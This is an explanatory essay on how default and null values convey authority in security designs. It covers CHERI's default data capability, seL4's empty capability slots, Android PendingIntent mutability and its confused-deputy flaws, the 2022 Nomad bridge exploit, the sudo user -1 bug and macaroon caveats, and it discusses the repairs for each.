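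A broad default can also turn a service into a confused deputy. For example, a service that copies data for the program in the third row might run in address mode with a default that covers all memory. If the program sends it the number 9000, the service reads the other component's data under its own authority. If the service instead required a capability and used it explicitly, the program would have none to send for that address.

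RISC-V has a register that always contains zero, and its meaning depends on the mode. For code that uses explicit capabilities, the register holds the null capability. A memory instruction that relied on it could never succeed, so the designers reserved those instruction codes for future use. In address mode, the register means address zero, and a read can succeed if ddc covers that address. RISC-V International's *Release with small clarifications following v0.9.9-ar20260707* lists a change confirming that instructions that load and store capabilities may also use the zero register in this mode.

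### Who sets the default

At reset, a processor that supports both CHERI and non-CHERI code starts with CHERI disabled, and the default data capability (ddc) nominally holds a root capability for all of memory, so an old operating system can start unchanged. The hardware never narrows this default by itself. RISC-V International's specification leaves that to the privileged software that sets up each program, normally the operating system's kernel. It requires only that the default be broad enough for the program to run, and gives a root capability as one possible setting.

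When CHERI is disabled, software can't use the CHERI instructions or access ddc, but the processor still checks memory accesses against ddc's last value. A kernel can therefore sandbox an old program by narrowing ddc, disabling CHERI at the program's privilege level and then starting the program, which can't change its own limits.

If CHERI stays enabled, a program can write to ddc without any special permission. It needs a valid capability to put there, so it can't gain authority it doesn't already hold. But if it has kept a broad capability in another register or in memory, it can put that capability back in ddc. A sandbox built on ddc therefore works only if the kernel leaves no broader capability within the program's reach. In Capsicum, by contrast, a process can't reverse cap_enter.

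Narrowing ddc can also interfere with an old kernel that doesn't support the register. The old value stays in place when a program calls the kernel, so the kernel runs with a default chosen by less trusted software. If that default is a null capability, the kernel's next memory access fails. The specification gives this kind of interference as a reason to disable CHERI for less privileged software.

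### Code that uses only capabilities

Engineers call software "pure-capability" if every memory access goes through an explicit capability. Kurd's (2025) slides on the RISC-V work, *CHERI standardisation*, list the hybrid arrangement, which combines pure-capability code with other code, as an option. A processor without that option has neither an address mode nor a ddc. RISC-V International's *Notable changes in the RISC-V CHERI specification since v0.9.7.1* describes a later rewrite of the hybrid chapter that renamed the mode bit but left the functionality unchanged.

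A hybrid processor can also run pure-capability programs, but the default capability then has to be set to null. The Linux kernel on Morello, Arm's experimental CHERI processor, didn't do this at first, and a note in the code marked it as work to be done. Brodsky, an Arm engineer, later submitted a patch to set the default to null. By then the kernel gave each new program separate root capabilities for the relevant regions of its memory, and the call that requests more memory also returned a capability. With a null default, an instruction that mistakenly uses a plain address fails immediately.

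Brodsky also changed how the kernel makes capabilities for hybrid programs. The kernel used to derive them from whatever ddc contained at reset. In his documentation patch, it derives them from a root capability it keeps for that purpose. Hybrid programs can still receive broad authority this way, but a reviewer can find the line of code that grants it.

CHERIoT has no default capability, because ddc belongs to the hybrid option and CHERIoT's existing format has no bit for switching modes. Only pure-capability code can run. The format can't express an infinite capability either. The machine starts with three root capabilities, one for executable memory, one for data and one for sealing (locking a capability so that nobody can use or alter it until authorised code unlocks it). No capability can permit both writing and executing.

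CHERIoT Platform (2025) released version 1.0 of the design in November 2025. The CHERI Alliance, an industry group, describes a processor core that follows this version and has no hybrid mode. Engineers can instead build the core as a plain RISC-V processor, but the certification request excludes that configuration. They therefore choose between the two when they build the hardware, and a CHERIoT build doesn't include a broad default capability to support old code.

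### Empty slots in seL4

RISC-V International's *CHERI Ratification Plan* lists seL4 among the operating systems adapted for CHERI. seL4 is a small kernel known for its machine-checked proofs of correctness, and it also runs on processors without CHERI. It uses capabilities to control memory, threads and messages between programs. The kernel stores these capabilities in tables of numbered slots, and a program makes a request by giving a slot number, much as a Unix program gives a file descriptor.

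In seL4, an empty slot contains a null capability, which refers to no object and carries no rights. If a program calls on slot 57 and the slot is empty, the kernel returns an "invalid capability" error and does nothing else. If the program sends a message without waiting for a reply, it doesn't receive the error, but the kernel still takes no action. The request gains no authority because the kernel chooses the operation by the type of capability in the slot, and the null type has no operations. The kernel also doesn't search the program's other slots for a capability that would make the request succeed, whereas Tymshare's operating system did search both of the compiler's sources of authority.

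The seL4 kernel leaves slot 0 of the first process's table empty. If a programmer forgets to set a variable and it stays at zero, a request that uses it reaches a null capability. Unix also numbers its file descriptors from zero, but descriptor 0 is normally the program's standard input, so a Unix program with the same mistake can read real data.

### The first process

Capabilities can only stay the same or get weaker as programs copy them, so some process has to start with broad authority. In seL4, this is the first user process. At boot, the kernel sets aside the memory it needs, then gives this process capabilities for the rest, along with control over interrupts and other hardware resources. The kernel keeps no reserve for later requests, so a process that needs a new thread or table must supply a capability for the memory that the object will occupy.

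Suppose 1,000 MB of memory remains after the kernel reserves what it needs, and the first process is starting a network driver. It creates a table of 256 null slots for the driver, then copies in one capability for a 2 MB buffer and another for the network card's control registers. The driver can use only those two objects because the other 254 slots are still null. If it needs more memory, another process has to provide it.

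The kernel doesn't force the first process to divide its authority sensibly. If that process copied its capabilities for all 1,000 MB into the driver's table, the kernel would honour them. Reviewers of an seL4 system therefore have to read the code that hands out the initial capabilities as carefully as an access policy.

seL4's first process and a CHERI processor at reset both have nearly unlimited authority over memory. The seL4 process must choose a capability slot each time it uses some of that authority, and a new program gets none unless someone copies a capability to it. In address mode, a CHERI processor applies the default data capability (ddc) to every access, and a new program can inherit the broad value just because nobody changed it. In both designs, a null capability should convey no authority, and a program should have broad authority only if someone deliberately passed it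 on.

### The case for a broad default

The reason for breaking this rule is to let people run their existing software. In a talk published by InfoQ, a software news site, a speaker explains that work on CHERI for phones, servers and similar machines has concentrated on gradual adoption because their owners have gigabytes of existing programs. Few would buy a design that required them to throw all of it away. The speaker presents CHERIoT, for microcontrollers, as the opposite extreme.

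This is a good argument for having ddc, but a weaker one for leaving it at its reset value. A program that nobody can recompile needs a default that covers its own data, not all of the machine's memory. A narrowed default would give roughly the protection shown in the third row of the earlier table, which covers the rest of the system but not the program itself.

Where source code is available, moving to pure-capability code reportedly requires few changes. RISC-V International reports that Capabilities Limited, a company that works on CHERI, changed 0.026% of the lines when it ported a desktop system including X11 and KDE. According to the ratification plan, more than 10,000 packages make full use of CHERI on CheriBSD, an adapted version of FreeBSD, while Linux runs a smaller set. These figures come from supporters of the technology, and the count of changed lines leaves out the time engineers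 spend finding them and testing the result.

Some of the work comes from habits that ordinary processors tolerate, such as sometimes moving a pointer outside its array and bringing it back before using it. RISC-V's standard formats allow this within a margin, but CHERIoT's format guarantees it only for the position just past the end, so code that ports easily to a server may need more changes on a small device. Pointers also take up twice the space, so a list of a million grows from 8 MB to 16 MB. The RISC-V specification names low performance overhead as a design goal, not a measured result.

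For some owners the obstacle is certification. OpenTitan (2026), an open-source project that designs security chips, announced in July 2026 that its next chip would support CHERI through an optional CHERIoT configuration. Customers with certified software that relies on an older form of memory protection can keep running that software unchanged. Even a port that changed only a few lines could require them to have the software certified again, and the 0.026% figure doesn't include that work.

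## Android: delegated requests with blank fields

Android lets an app prepare a request, leave some of its fields blank and hand it to another app to send later. For years, Android by default let the second app fill in those fields, then carried out the completed request with the first app's permissions. In seL4, by contrast, a request that uses an empty slot fails.

### Naming the receiver or searching for one

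Android runs each app under a separate user identity with its own permissions, such as permission to make phone calls or read contacts. An app consists of components, including activities (screens) and services (which work in the background). An app can start a component of its own or of another app by sending an intent, a message that describes the action to perform. According to Android Developers, Google's documentation for programmers, an intent can contain a component name, an action such as "view" or "send", the address of the data to act on, and extras (additional values such as the text of a message).

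The component name in an intent is optional. If an intent includes one, it is explicit, and Android delivers it to that component. Otherwise it is implicit, and Android looks for a receiver by comparing it with filters, in which installed apps list the kinds of request they accept. When a user shares a photo, for example, every app that accepts photos matches, and Android shows a list to choose from. If only one app matches, it opens immediately.

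Leaving the recipient blank works well for photos, because the developer can't know which apps the user has. It works poorly for background services, because the user can't see which one starts. Since Android 5.0, the system has refused to connect an app to a service through an implicit intent. *Ghera* (2017), a collection of vulnerable apps for testing security tools, describes cases where several components have the same filter and the system picks the one with the highest priority. An app that the user installs later can therefore receive a request that a developer meant for one of their own components.

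### A request that carries its creator's authority

A PendingIntent stores an intent for another app to send later. *PITracker* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a weather app that shows a notification about tomorrow's forecast. The app prepares an intent that opens its forecast screen. A system service records the intent and gives the app a reference to the record, which the app attaches to the notification. When the user taps the notification, the system finds the record and opens the screen with the weather app's identity and permissions.

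A PendingIntent is close to a capability. Google's Android Developers reference page, *PendingIntent*, describes it as a reference to a token that the system maintains. An app that passes a PendingIntent to another app gives the recipient the right to perform the stored operation with the creator's identity and permissions, so the recipient needs no permission of its own. The creator can cancel the PendingIntent or limit it to one use with the flag FLAG_ONE_SHOT. It keeps working after the creator's process has ended.

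A PendingIntent, used properly, prevents a confused deputy. Suppose a payment app needs to return a customer to a shop app's private "order complete" screen. If the shop app put an ordinary intent in its message, the payment app would have to launch it with its own authority, so a malicious shop app could name one of the payment app's private screens instead. With a PendingIntent, the system launches the intent with the shop app's authority, so the payment app can open the shop app's private screen without exposing its own.

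However, a PendingIntent carries all of its creator's permissions, whereas a capability for one file carries rights to just that file. Only the fields of the stored intent limit what a holder can do with those permissions. Android also treats two intents as the same request if they differ only in their extras. If an app updates its PendingIntent with new extras for a second recipient, the first recipient can send the new version too, although nobody gave it to them.

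### How app B completes app A's request

Suppose app A has permission to make phone calls and app B does not. App A wraps an empty intent in a PendingIntent and sends it where app B can receive it. App B can then fill in the blank fields with its own values when it sends the request.

| Part of the request | Set by app A | Supplied by app B | What the system uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | blank | make a call | make a call |
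| Data | blank | a phone number | that number |
| Component | blank | nothing | a matching component, found by search |
| Identity and permissions | app A's | none | app A's |

The system merges the two sets of values field by field. For the action, it uses B's value if that value is not null and either A's value is null or A has set a flag that allows replacement. Otherwise it keeps A's value. Whoever holds the PendingIntent can therefore fill in a field that A left blank.

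The rule is stricter for a blank component, which the holder can fill in only if the creator has set a special flag. Few apps set it. *PIAnalyzer* (Groß, Tiwari and Hammer, 2018), the first study of the problem, stated that a holder could fill in a blank component, but Zhang and colleagues read the code that merges the fields and found that the flag is required. This requirement protects less than it seems to, because the holder can fill in the action or the package (the name of the app that should receive the request), and the system's search then finds a component.

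Before placing the call, the system checks whether app A has permission to make phone calls. A does, so the check passes, even though app B chose the action and the number. Nothing in A's request limited either choice.

Groß and colleagues describe a vulnerability in Android 4. When an app asked the Settings app to add an account, Settings created a PendingIntent around an empty intent and passed it to whichever app handled that type of account. The code labelled the PendingIntent as the caller's identity, so its developers had little reason to put an action in it. But because Settings ran with system privileges, the recipient could fill in the empty intent with a command to erase the phone. Google fixed this in Android 5.0 by specifying the intent's destination. In February 2018, 17.4% of Android devices still ran version 4.

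### Two faults with different repairs

App A's empty request had two faults, either of which can occur alone. The holder could fill in its blank fields, and the system had to search for its destination. A PendingIntent is mutable if the holder may fill in blank fields, and immutable if the system ignores whatever the holder supplies.

| | Destination named | Destination found by search |
|---|---|---|
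| Immutable | the chosen component receives the creator's request | another app may receive the creator's request |
| Mutable | the chosen component receives the request, with values the holder added | the holder can change the request and influence where it goes |

When a PendingIntent is immutable but has no named destination (top right cell), a malicious app can't alter the request but can intercept it, read its contents and stop it from reaching the right component. Naming the destination of a mutable PendingIntent (bottom left cell) keeps the request inside the chosen component, but a malicious app can still add extras.

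Extras can make a mutable PendingIntent exploitable even when the developer has named its destination. OPPO ZIWU Cyber Security Lab, a phone maker's research group, found an app whose notification held a mutable PendingIntent for a named private screen. That screen was itself a deputy, because it would launch any intent it found in a particular extra. A holder of the PendingIntent could add that extra and so start any protected component of the app.

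### What researchers counted before Android 14

In the 2018 study, Groß and colleagues ran their tool on 1,000 random apps from Google Play. It found at least one PendingIntent with no named destination in 435 of them. It reported 1,358 insecure uses, of which 70, in 62 apps, were vulnerabilities and 1,288 were warnings. The tool classed a use as a vulnerability if the app also sent the PendingIntent inside another implicit intent, which a malicious app could receive. Third-party libraries contained 80% of the vulnerabilities, so many of the apps' developers had not written the faulty code. The researchers checked the reports for ten apps by hand and found nine correct.

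The tool gave only a warning if the app passed the PendingIntent to a part of the Android system, on the assumption that the system wouldn't let the PendingIntent reach a malicious app. *Re-route Your Intent for Privilege Escalation* (He and Chen, 2021) showed that this assumption was wrong. Other apps could obtain PendingIntents from notifications, from panels that the Settings app shares and from a media service. Some of the 1,288 warnings may therefore have flagged real vulnerabilities.

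He and Chen also showed that setting the action did not make a PendingIntent safe, contrary to a common belief. A holder could use the remaining blank fields to send the request to its own app and give that app temporary access to data that the creator could read. The OPPO lab describes one case in which Android's System UI, which had permission to read contacts, showed a notification after each screen recording. An app with access to notifications could use the attached PendingIntent to read the address book. Some of the other flaws did limited harm on standard Android because it restricts the data that its most privileged account can share, though a phone maker's changes could remove that restriction. Google has fixed these cases, at first by naming the destination and later mostly by making the PendingIntents immutable.

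Zhang and colleagues counted notifications as a way for a PendingIntent to reach other apps. They flagged potential threats in 2,939 of 10,000 apps from five third-party markets and in 214 of the 1,412 apps pre-installed on six phones. They confirmed 11 exploitable flaws among the pre-installed apps, and the phone makers acknowledged all of them.

The largest survey, *PendingMutent* (Duraisamy Soundrapandian, Rubio-Medrano and colleagues, 2025), covered 180,606 apps and counted those that sent an unsafe PendingIntent through an implicit intent.

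| Study | Apps examined | Apps flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groß and colleagues | 1,000 from Google Play | 62 | 6.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10,000 from other markets | 2,939 | 29.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,412 pre-installed | 214 | 15.2% |
| Duraisamy Soundrapandian and colleagues | 180,606 from several collections | 3,993 | 2.2% |

The shares don't form a trend, because the studies used different markets and different definitions of exposure. They also don't show the effect of the Android 14 rule, since even the 2025 survey covered only apps built for Android 12L or earlier.

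### Three changes to the default

Google first offered a safe option, then required a choice, and finally blocked the most dangerous combination.

| Android version | Year | Rule for new PendingIntents | If the developer sets neither mutability flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2015 | FLAG_IMMUTABLE is available | mutable |
| 12 | 2021 | the developer must set FLAG_IMMUTABLE or FLAG_MUTABLE | error |
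| 14 | 2023 | a mutable PendingIntent must also name a component or package | error |

The optional flag changed little by itself. In the 2025 survey, only 3,992 of 315,417 PendingIntents (about 1.3%) were immutable. Some of the surveyed apps may be older than the flag, but the share was still only about 3% in the Google Play part of the sample.

According to He and Chen, their reports prompted the Android 12 change. Google could instead have made PendingIntents immutable by default, but that would have silently broken some existing apps. For example, when a user types a reply into a notification, the system adds the text to the app's PendingIntent. If the PendingIntent were immutable, the system would discard the text and the app would receive an empty reply. An error at creation makes the developer decide whether the PendingIntent should be mutable before the user has typed anything.

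Whether the Android 12 and 14 rules apply to an app depends on the Android version its developer declares as its target. An app that targets Android 11 keeps the mutable default even on a new phone. In the preprint *Exploiting PendingIntent Provenance Confusion to Spoof Android SDK Authentication*, Khinda (2026) reports that about 90% of active devices ran Android 12 or later in late 2025, and concludes that the requirement for FLAG_IMMUTABLE is practically universal. That conclusion is too strong, because the rule also depends on the app's target version and accepts FLAG_MUTABLE as well.

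### The override in Android 14

According to Android Developers, if an app that targets Android 14 creates a mutable PendingIntent that names neither a component nor a package, the system throws an exception. If the PendingIntent names only a package, the system still has to find a component, but it looks only within that package.

A developer can turn off the block for one PendingIntent by adding FLAG_ALLOW_UNSAFE_IMPLICIT_INTENT. In *Define FLAG_ALLOW_UNSAFE_IMPLICIT_INTENT for PendingIntent*, a change to Android's source code, Assanova explains that some cases require an implicit intent. The change added only a warning at first and postponed the block until the Android team had moved the platform's own code to safer PendingIntents. Apps that target older versions still get only a warning in the log.

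The block exempts PendingIntents that return a result to an activity. *Ignore PendingResults when checking for mutable implicit PendingIntents* (Assanova) explains that the system has already tied these to a target. The system therefore doesn't need to search for one when their component field is blank, so a check of that field alone would refuse a safe request.

The rule caused visible failures. On Intercom Community, the forum of a customer-messaging company, a developer reported that version 15.4.0 of the company's library crashed on an Android 14 phone. The error message names the override but recommends FLAG_IMMUTABLE for new PendingIntents with an implicit intent. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for denying by default partly because it leads to reports like this.

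### Choosing the unsafe value

A developer whose app stops with an error about a missing flag can remove the error by adding either FLAG_IMMUTABLE or FLAG_MUTABLE. Google's automatic code check, Android Open Source Project's *Missing PendingIntent mutability flag*, treats the omission as a fatal error and recommends FLAG_IMMUTABLE in almost every case. But the check also accepts FLAG_MUTABLE, which a developer in a hurry may pick because it preserves the app's old behaviour.

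Security guidance differs on whether naming the destination makes a changeable PendingIntent acceptable. CodeQL's *Use of implicit PendingIntents*, a rule for scanning source code, accepts a PendingIntent whose fields can be changed if the developer names its destination and delivers the PendingIntent to a named app. OWASP's *Uses of Insecure PendingIntent*, a test example from a software security foundation, fails a PendingIntent with FLAG_MUTABLE even if its destination is explicit. Android 14, like CodeQL, allows changeable fields when the destination is named. The private screen that launched whatever it found in an extra is a good reason to prefer OWASP's stricter rule, at least until someone has reviewed how the destination uses its extras.

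A forced choice does make that review easier. Before Android 12, a reviewer looking for mutable PendingIntents had to find code where a flag was missing. In newer apps, the reviewer can search for FLAG_MUTABLE and the override, and ask the developer to justify each use. Accepting replies in a notification is a valid reason to use FLAG_MUTABLE, and the developer can still name the component and set the action, leaving only the reply text open. There appears to be no published count of how many apps targeting Android 14 use FLAG_MUTABLE or the override, so it is unclear how often developers choose the unsafe value.

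Making a PendingIntent immutable and naming its destination does not control which app holds it, so it can still be misused. Khinda examines services that accept a PendingIntent as proof of which app is calling, by reading the creator's name from it. An app with access to notifications can obtain another app's PendingIntent and present it as its own. The creator's name is genuine, but it does not identify the app that sent the PendingIntent. Khinda's repair is a direct connection on which the service gets the caller's identity from the operating system's kernel.

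## The Nomad bridge: a zero value accepted as proof

The Nomad bridge, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains, kept a record of which requests had been proved. The requests that emptied the bridge had no entry in that record. The bridge's software read the missing entry as zero, and zero was on its list of trusted values, so it accepted the requests. The missing value was in the bridge's own records, whereas on Android it was a field in the request that another app could fill in.

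### How a message releases money

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. Programs called smart contracts run on it and can hold money, but a contract on one chain can't read another chain's data. A bridge moves tokens between chains by locking them on the first and creating the same number of substitutes on the second. To get the originals back, the user destroys the substitutes, and the bridge pays out from its locked pool. Nomad connected five chains, and its pool on one of them, Ethereum, held about $190 million.

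Before paying, the contract on Ethereum must verify that somebody destroyed substitute tokens on another chain, such as Moonbeam. Odysseus's *Nomad*, a thread by a member of the Nomad team, explains how. A contract on Moonbeam adds each outgoing message to a batch and calculates the batch's Merkle root, a single number that depends on every message in it. Nomad then sends the root to Ethereum, where a contract called Replica records it and accepts it after a waiting period. Anyone can prove that a message belongs to the batch by giving Replica the message's hash (a fixed-length number calculated from its contents) and 32 other numbers. Replica calculates a root from these, and the proof succeeds if the result is an accepted root.

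Once someone has proved a message, anyone can call Replica to process it. Replica passes the message to the bridge's token contract, which pays the recipient named in it. The token contract relies on Replica to check the proof, so any message that Replica accepts in effect authorizes the release of funds.

### The check, with values

In the version that failed, Replica used two tables. The first mapped each message to the root used to prove it, and the second mapped each accepted root to the time from which it was valid. To process a message, Replica looked up its root and then that root's time, and rejected the message if the time was zero or in the future.

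An Ethereum contract that reads an unwritten table entry gets zero rather than an error. An unproved message therefore had a root of zero, and an unaccepted root had a time of zero. The test for a zero time should have stopped both. But *The Nomad Bridge Hack* (Behnke, 2022), citing Nomad's own post-mortem, explains that the table of root times had an entry for root zero, with a time of 1. Ethereum counts time in seconds from the start of 1970, so that time had long passed.

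Suppose the current time is 5,000 and Replica accepted root R from time 4,000.

| Message | Value stored for the message | Time stored for that root | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved under root R | R | 4,000 | pass |
| Already processed | 2, a marker for "processed" | not looked up | refuse |
| Never proved, if root zero has no entry | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| Never proved, with Nomad's entry for root zero | 0 | 1 | pass |

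The code is the same in the last two rows. It rejects unknown roots by checking the time recorded for a root, but before that check ran, the missing proof had already been turned into a root with a valid entry.

### Three ordinary choices

An empty entry on Ethereum normally reads as zero. Zero is also a normal starting value, and ITPro's *Nomad crypto bridge drained of $190 million through “chaotic” exploit* quotes the researcher samczsun calling this "a common practice". Replica's set-up code accepted whatever root Nomad gave it, and Nomad gave it zero, presumably because a new bridge has no earlier messages.

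The remaining choice was to store a root as evidence of proof. BlockSec's *Attack Analysis* (2022) compares Replica's code before and after an update. The older version gave each message a status of none, proved or processed, and processed only messages marked as proved. Accepting zero as a root was harmless in that version, because a message was marked as proved only if its proof produced an accepted root, and no real proof produces zero. The newer version stored the root itself instead of the proved mark. BlockSec considers this change reasonable on its own, since a message is ready to process as soon as its root is valid. However, a message that had never been proved now had a stored root of zero, which the table of accepted roots listed as trusted.

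Accounts differ on when zero became a trusted root. Some say the June 2022 upgrade introduced it. BlockSec found the same set-up code in the versions before and after that upgrade, and gmhacker.eth, in *Hack Analysis*, dates the zero to an upgrade on April 21. The US Federal Trade Commission's complaint against Nomad's operator, *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc*, says that an existing entry interacted with a code update on June 21. Together, the complaint and BlockSec's comparison suggest that the zero did no harm until the code changed. Stephens, in *Bridge Misconfiguration Vulnerabilities*, instead describes sound code with a bad setting. That seems to understate the flaw in the code, which had stopped distinguishing a missing root from a real one.

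### August 1, 2022

| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 21 | Nomad records zero as an accepted root, by gmhacker.eth's account |
| June 9 | the security firm Quantstamp reports on its audit of Nomad |
| June 21 | Nomad updates Replica's code |
| August 1, 21:32 UTC | the first large withdrawals take place |
| Within hours | the pool falls from $190.74 million to $1,794 |
| August 15 | people have returned more than $33 million |

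The first withdrawals were four transactions in a single block. Each took 100 units of a token that tracks bitcoin, worth about $2.3 million, for a total of roughly $9 million. Behnke counted 960 transactions and 1,175 withdrawals in the whole theft.

Most participants didn't need to understand the flaw, because transactions on Ethereum are public and they could copy one that had worked, substituting their own address as the recipient. An exact copy would have failed, because Replica kept a record of the messages it had processed. But changing the recipient produced a different message with a different hash. The table had no entry for that hash, so Replica read the message's root as zero and accepted the message. A working bridge would have rejected the altered message because it no longer matched any batch. According to Ynet's *ישראלי שלקח חלק בגניבת 190 מיליון דולר בקריפטו*, research by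 the exchange Coinbase found that about 88% of the addresses involved belonged to copycats, who took about $88 million.

The FTC says that about $186 million was taken, about $37.5 million was recovered, and users lost more than $100 million. Some of the recovered money came from people who had withdrawn funds to protect them. In December 2025, the FTC proposed an order that would require the company to return any recovered money it still held. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Blockchain Firm Agrees to Pay Victims of Hack in FTC Settlement* (2025).

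Israel's Supreme Court, in an extradition case about the Nomad theft, read "intrusion into computer material" broadly enough to include exploiting programming errors, as Globes' *חשוד בגניבת טוקנים בשווי מיליוני דולרים הוסגר לארה"ב* reports. Under that reading, a contract that anyone can call has not necessarily permitted whatever it accepts. Israel has since extradited the accused man to the United States. His lawyer says he denies the charges.

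### What the auditors had warned about

According to The Record's *FTC orders crypto platform Nomad to distribute $37.5 million after 2022 theft*, Quantstamp's audit had described "precisely the scenario that took place", and the auditors wrote that Nomad's team "has misunderstood the issue". "Precisely" is probably too strong. Tong's *You Could Have Found the Nomad Hack* reports that, according to Quantstamp, Nomad introduced the faulty code after the audit had begun. By Tong's measurement, auditors had reviewed only 18.6% of the Replica code that Nomad deployed. Tong works for a competing audit firm and was promoting a tool that tracks such gaps, but anyone can inspect the code used in the comparison.

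The FTC says Nomad wrote the June update in response to a security audit. It appears that the auditors raised a concern about the proof check and that Nomad's response included new code the auditors had not reviewed. The FTC's complaint says Nomad's tests mostly confirmed that valid messages passed and did not try certain invalid ones. A test with an unproved message would have exposed the flaw if the test contract also accepted zero as a root.

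### Sudo and user number minus one

Sudo, a Unix command that lets permitted users run programs as another user, had a similar flaw, CVE-2019-14287, until October 2019. Unix identifies users by number, and root, the administrator, is number 0. In *Sudo*, the program's maintainer, Todd Miller (2019), gives the example of a policy that lets Bob run the text editor vi as any user except root. If Bob named user number -1 as the target, the policy check allowed the request because -1 is not root's number.

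Sudo runs as root so that it can switch to other users. It next made a system call to change its user number to minus one. Such calls set several user numbers at once, and minus one means "leave this one unchanged", so that a program can change some and keep others. Sudo therefore remained root, and Bob's editor ran as root too.

The logs were also misleading, because sudo recorded the target user as 4,294,967,295, which is the same 32-bit value as minus one. Anyone searching the log for commands run as root would have missed the command. Sudo also skipped the extra steps that administrators can attach to a user's session, because the password database had no user with that number.

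Red Hat's *CVE-2019-14287* notes that only unusual policies of this kind were at risk, and that Bob could run only the permitted command as root. The second limit doesn't help much if the command is a text editor, because an editor running as root can change almost any file. The policy combined a wildcard, "ALL", with an exclusion for root. Minus one matched the wildcard but not the exclusion. If the administrator had instead listed the 20 users Bob could run the command as, minus one would have matched none of them.

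| | Special value | How one layer reads it | How the other layer reads it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nomad | 0 | message table: nobody has proved this | root table: trusted since set-up | unproved messages release funds |
| Sudo | −1 | policy check: a user other than root | kernel: leave the user unchanged | the command runs as root |

A single team can create this kind of mismatch within one program. Nomad's two tables were in the same contract, a few lines of code apart, whereas sudo's developers had to know a convention from the kernel, which other people wrote.

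### Why the failure applies to capabilities

Neither sudo nor the Nomad bridge is a pure capability system. Sudo consults a written policy and then acts with root's ambient authority. Replica accepted requests from anyone, and the token contract paid them from a pool that it alone controlled. The contract was a confused deputy, because it used its own authority to pay thieves who had no right to the money.

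A capability system also has to store a value that means "nothing here", and every layer that handles this value has to treat it as granting no authority. In seL4 and CHERI a null capability grants none, but software built on top can still get this wrong. Suppose a service keeps its customers' capabilities in numbered slots, with its own in slot 0, and looks up each customer's slot number in a separate table. If the table returns zero for an unknown customer, the service will use its own capability on that customer's behalf. The kernel wouldn't catch the error, because both the slot and the capability are valid.

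### Repairs and what they miss

The smallest repair is to reject the special value. Replica could refuse any message whose stored root is zero, and sudo could refuse minus one before it consults the policy. This would have stopped both failures, but it works only for values that somebody has thought of. A check that compares text with "-1" would miss 4,294,967,295, its unsigned 32-bit equivalent. Nomad's message table also had other special values, with 1 meaning "proved under the old version" and 2 meaning "processed". Payment checks must also handle "not a number". The programmer must also repeat the check wherever code reads the message table.

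Storing "proved" as a separate state, as Replica's older version did, is safer because an empty entry then means "none", and code that requires "proved" rejects it without a special test. But if Nomad accepted a false root by mistake, anyone with a matching proof could still get a message marked as proved. Withdrawing the root would not have stopped messages already proved under it, because the older version, unlike the newer one, didn't recheck the root when it processed a message. A better design would store both the state and the root, and require both to be valid.

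Programmers can also give proved and unproved messages different types, or categories of value that the compiler keeps apart. Only the proof checker can create a value of the proved type, and the function that releases funds accepts only that type. If a programmer forgets the proof check, the compiler reports an error before the program runs. Within the program, a proved value works much like a capability, because other code can't forge it and it refers to one particular message. The equivalent for sudo is one type for "change to this user" and another for "leave unchanged".

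This protection ends when a value leaves the program. A contract that saves a proved message and reads it back later gets plain numbers from storage, and must check again whether they represent a proof. Sudo likewise has to pass the kernel a plain number. Using types also doesn't guarantee that the rule for creating a proved value is correct. Zellic's *Insufficient block validation* describes a bridge written in Rust, a language with an explicit value, None, for a missing item. The bridge accepted a zero deposit root whenever the request gave None for the last deposit, even if a deposit existed. The type correctly distinguished "missing" from "zero", but the code didn't verify the requester's claim that the deposit was missing.

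Stephens recommends writing down the rule that a message with a zero proof entry must never be processed, and testing it against the live contract as well as a test copy. He runs a firm that sells a tool for this, but his reason is good. A test copy has whatever settings its author chose, so it can pass while the deployed contract fails. Sudo could apply the same idea each time it runs, by checking with the kernel which user it has become and stopping if that isn't the user requested.

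A test on a live bridge may find the fault only when money is already at risk, so someone must also be able to stop payments quickly. According to the FTC, Nomad had no switch for doing this. It first heard of the suspicious transactions from a social media user, and its response depended on an engineer who was sending pieces of code through a chat while on a plane. Nomad shut the bridge down only after the pool was empty.

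## Macaroons and cloud trust policies: what a missing condition permits

The Nomad bridge lost its money because Replica treated a missing proof as approval, though the developers meant a message without a proof to release nothing. In some permission formats, a missing condition is meant to allow access. A macaroon, a kind of access token designed by researchers at Google and two universities, carries full authority when its list of conditions is empty, and each added condition reduces that authority. Cloud access policies often contain a similar list, but the rest of the policy denies any access it doesn't explicitly grant.

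### Lists of grants and lists of restrictions

An access control list is usually grant-based. Each entry permits something, and the system allows a request if at least one entry matches it. In a restriction-based format, each entry is a condition, and the system allows a request only if every condition holds. For a request r:

- grants: allow r if g₁(r) ∨ g₂(r) ∨ … ∨ gₙ(r)
- restrictions: allow r if c₁(r) ∧ c₂(r) ∧ … ∧ cₙ(r)

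When the list is empty, "at least one" is false and "every" is true. An empty list of targets passed the delete service's check for the same reason.

| | List of grants | List of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| The list is empty | permits nothing | permits everything |
| Somebody adds an entry | permits the same or more | permits the same or less |
| An entry goes missing | permits the same or less | permits the same or more |
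| The system can't interpret an entry | can safely ignore it | must refuse the request |

The third row matters most in practice because a missing restriction stops nobody's work and so can go unnoticed, whereas users soon report a missing grant. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the same reason for denying by default.

### The chain of keyed hashes

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed the format for online services whose users want to pass on part of their access. A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and a signature. The service computes the signature with HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a fixed-length number. Nobody can compute that number without the key, or work back from the number to the key. If K is a secret key that only the service knows, then:

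- S₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
- Sᵢ = HMAC(Sᵢ₋₁, caveat i), for each caveat in turn

Each result becomes the key for the next step, and the macaroon carries only the last one.

Suppose a storage service holds 1,000 numbered blocks of data that its users can read and write. The first two caveats below come from the paper's example.

| Caveats in the token | Signature | What the token permits |
|---|---|---|
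| none | S₀ | reading and writing all 1,000 blocks, with no time limit |
| block is between 100 and 500 | S₁ | reading and writing 401 blocks, with no time limit |
| the same, and operation is "read" | S₂ | reading 401 blocks, with no time limit |
| the same, and time is before 3 pm today | S₃ | reading 401 blocks until 3 pm |

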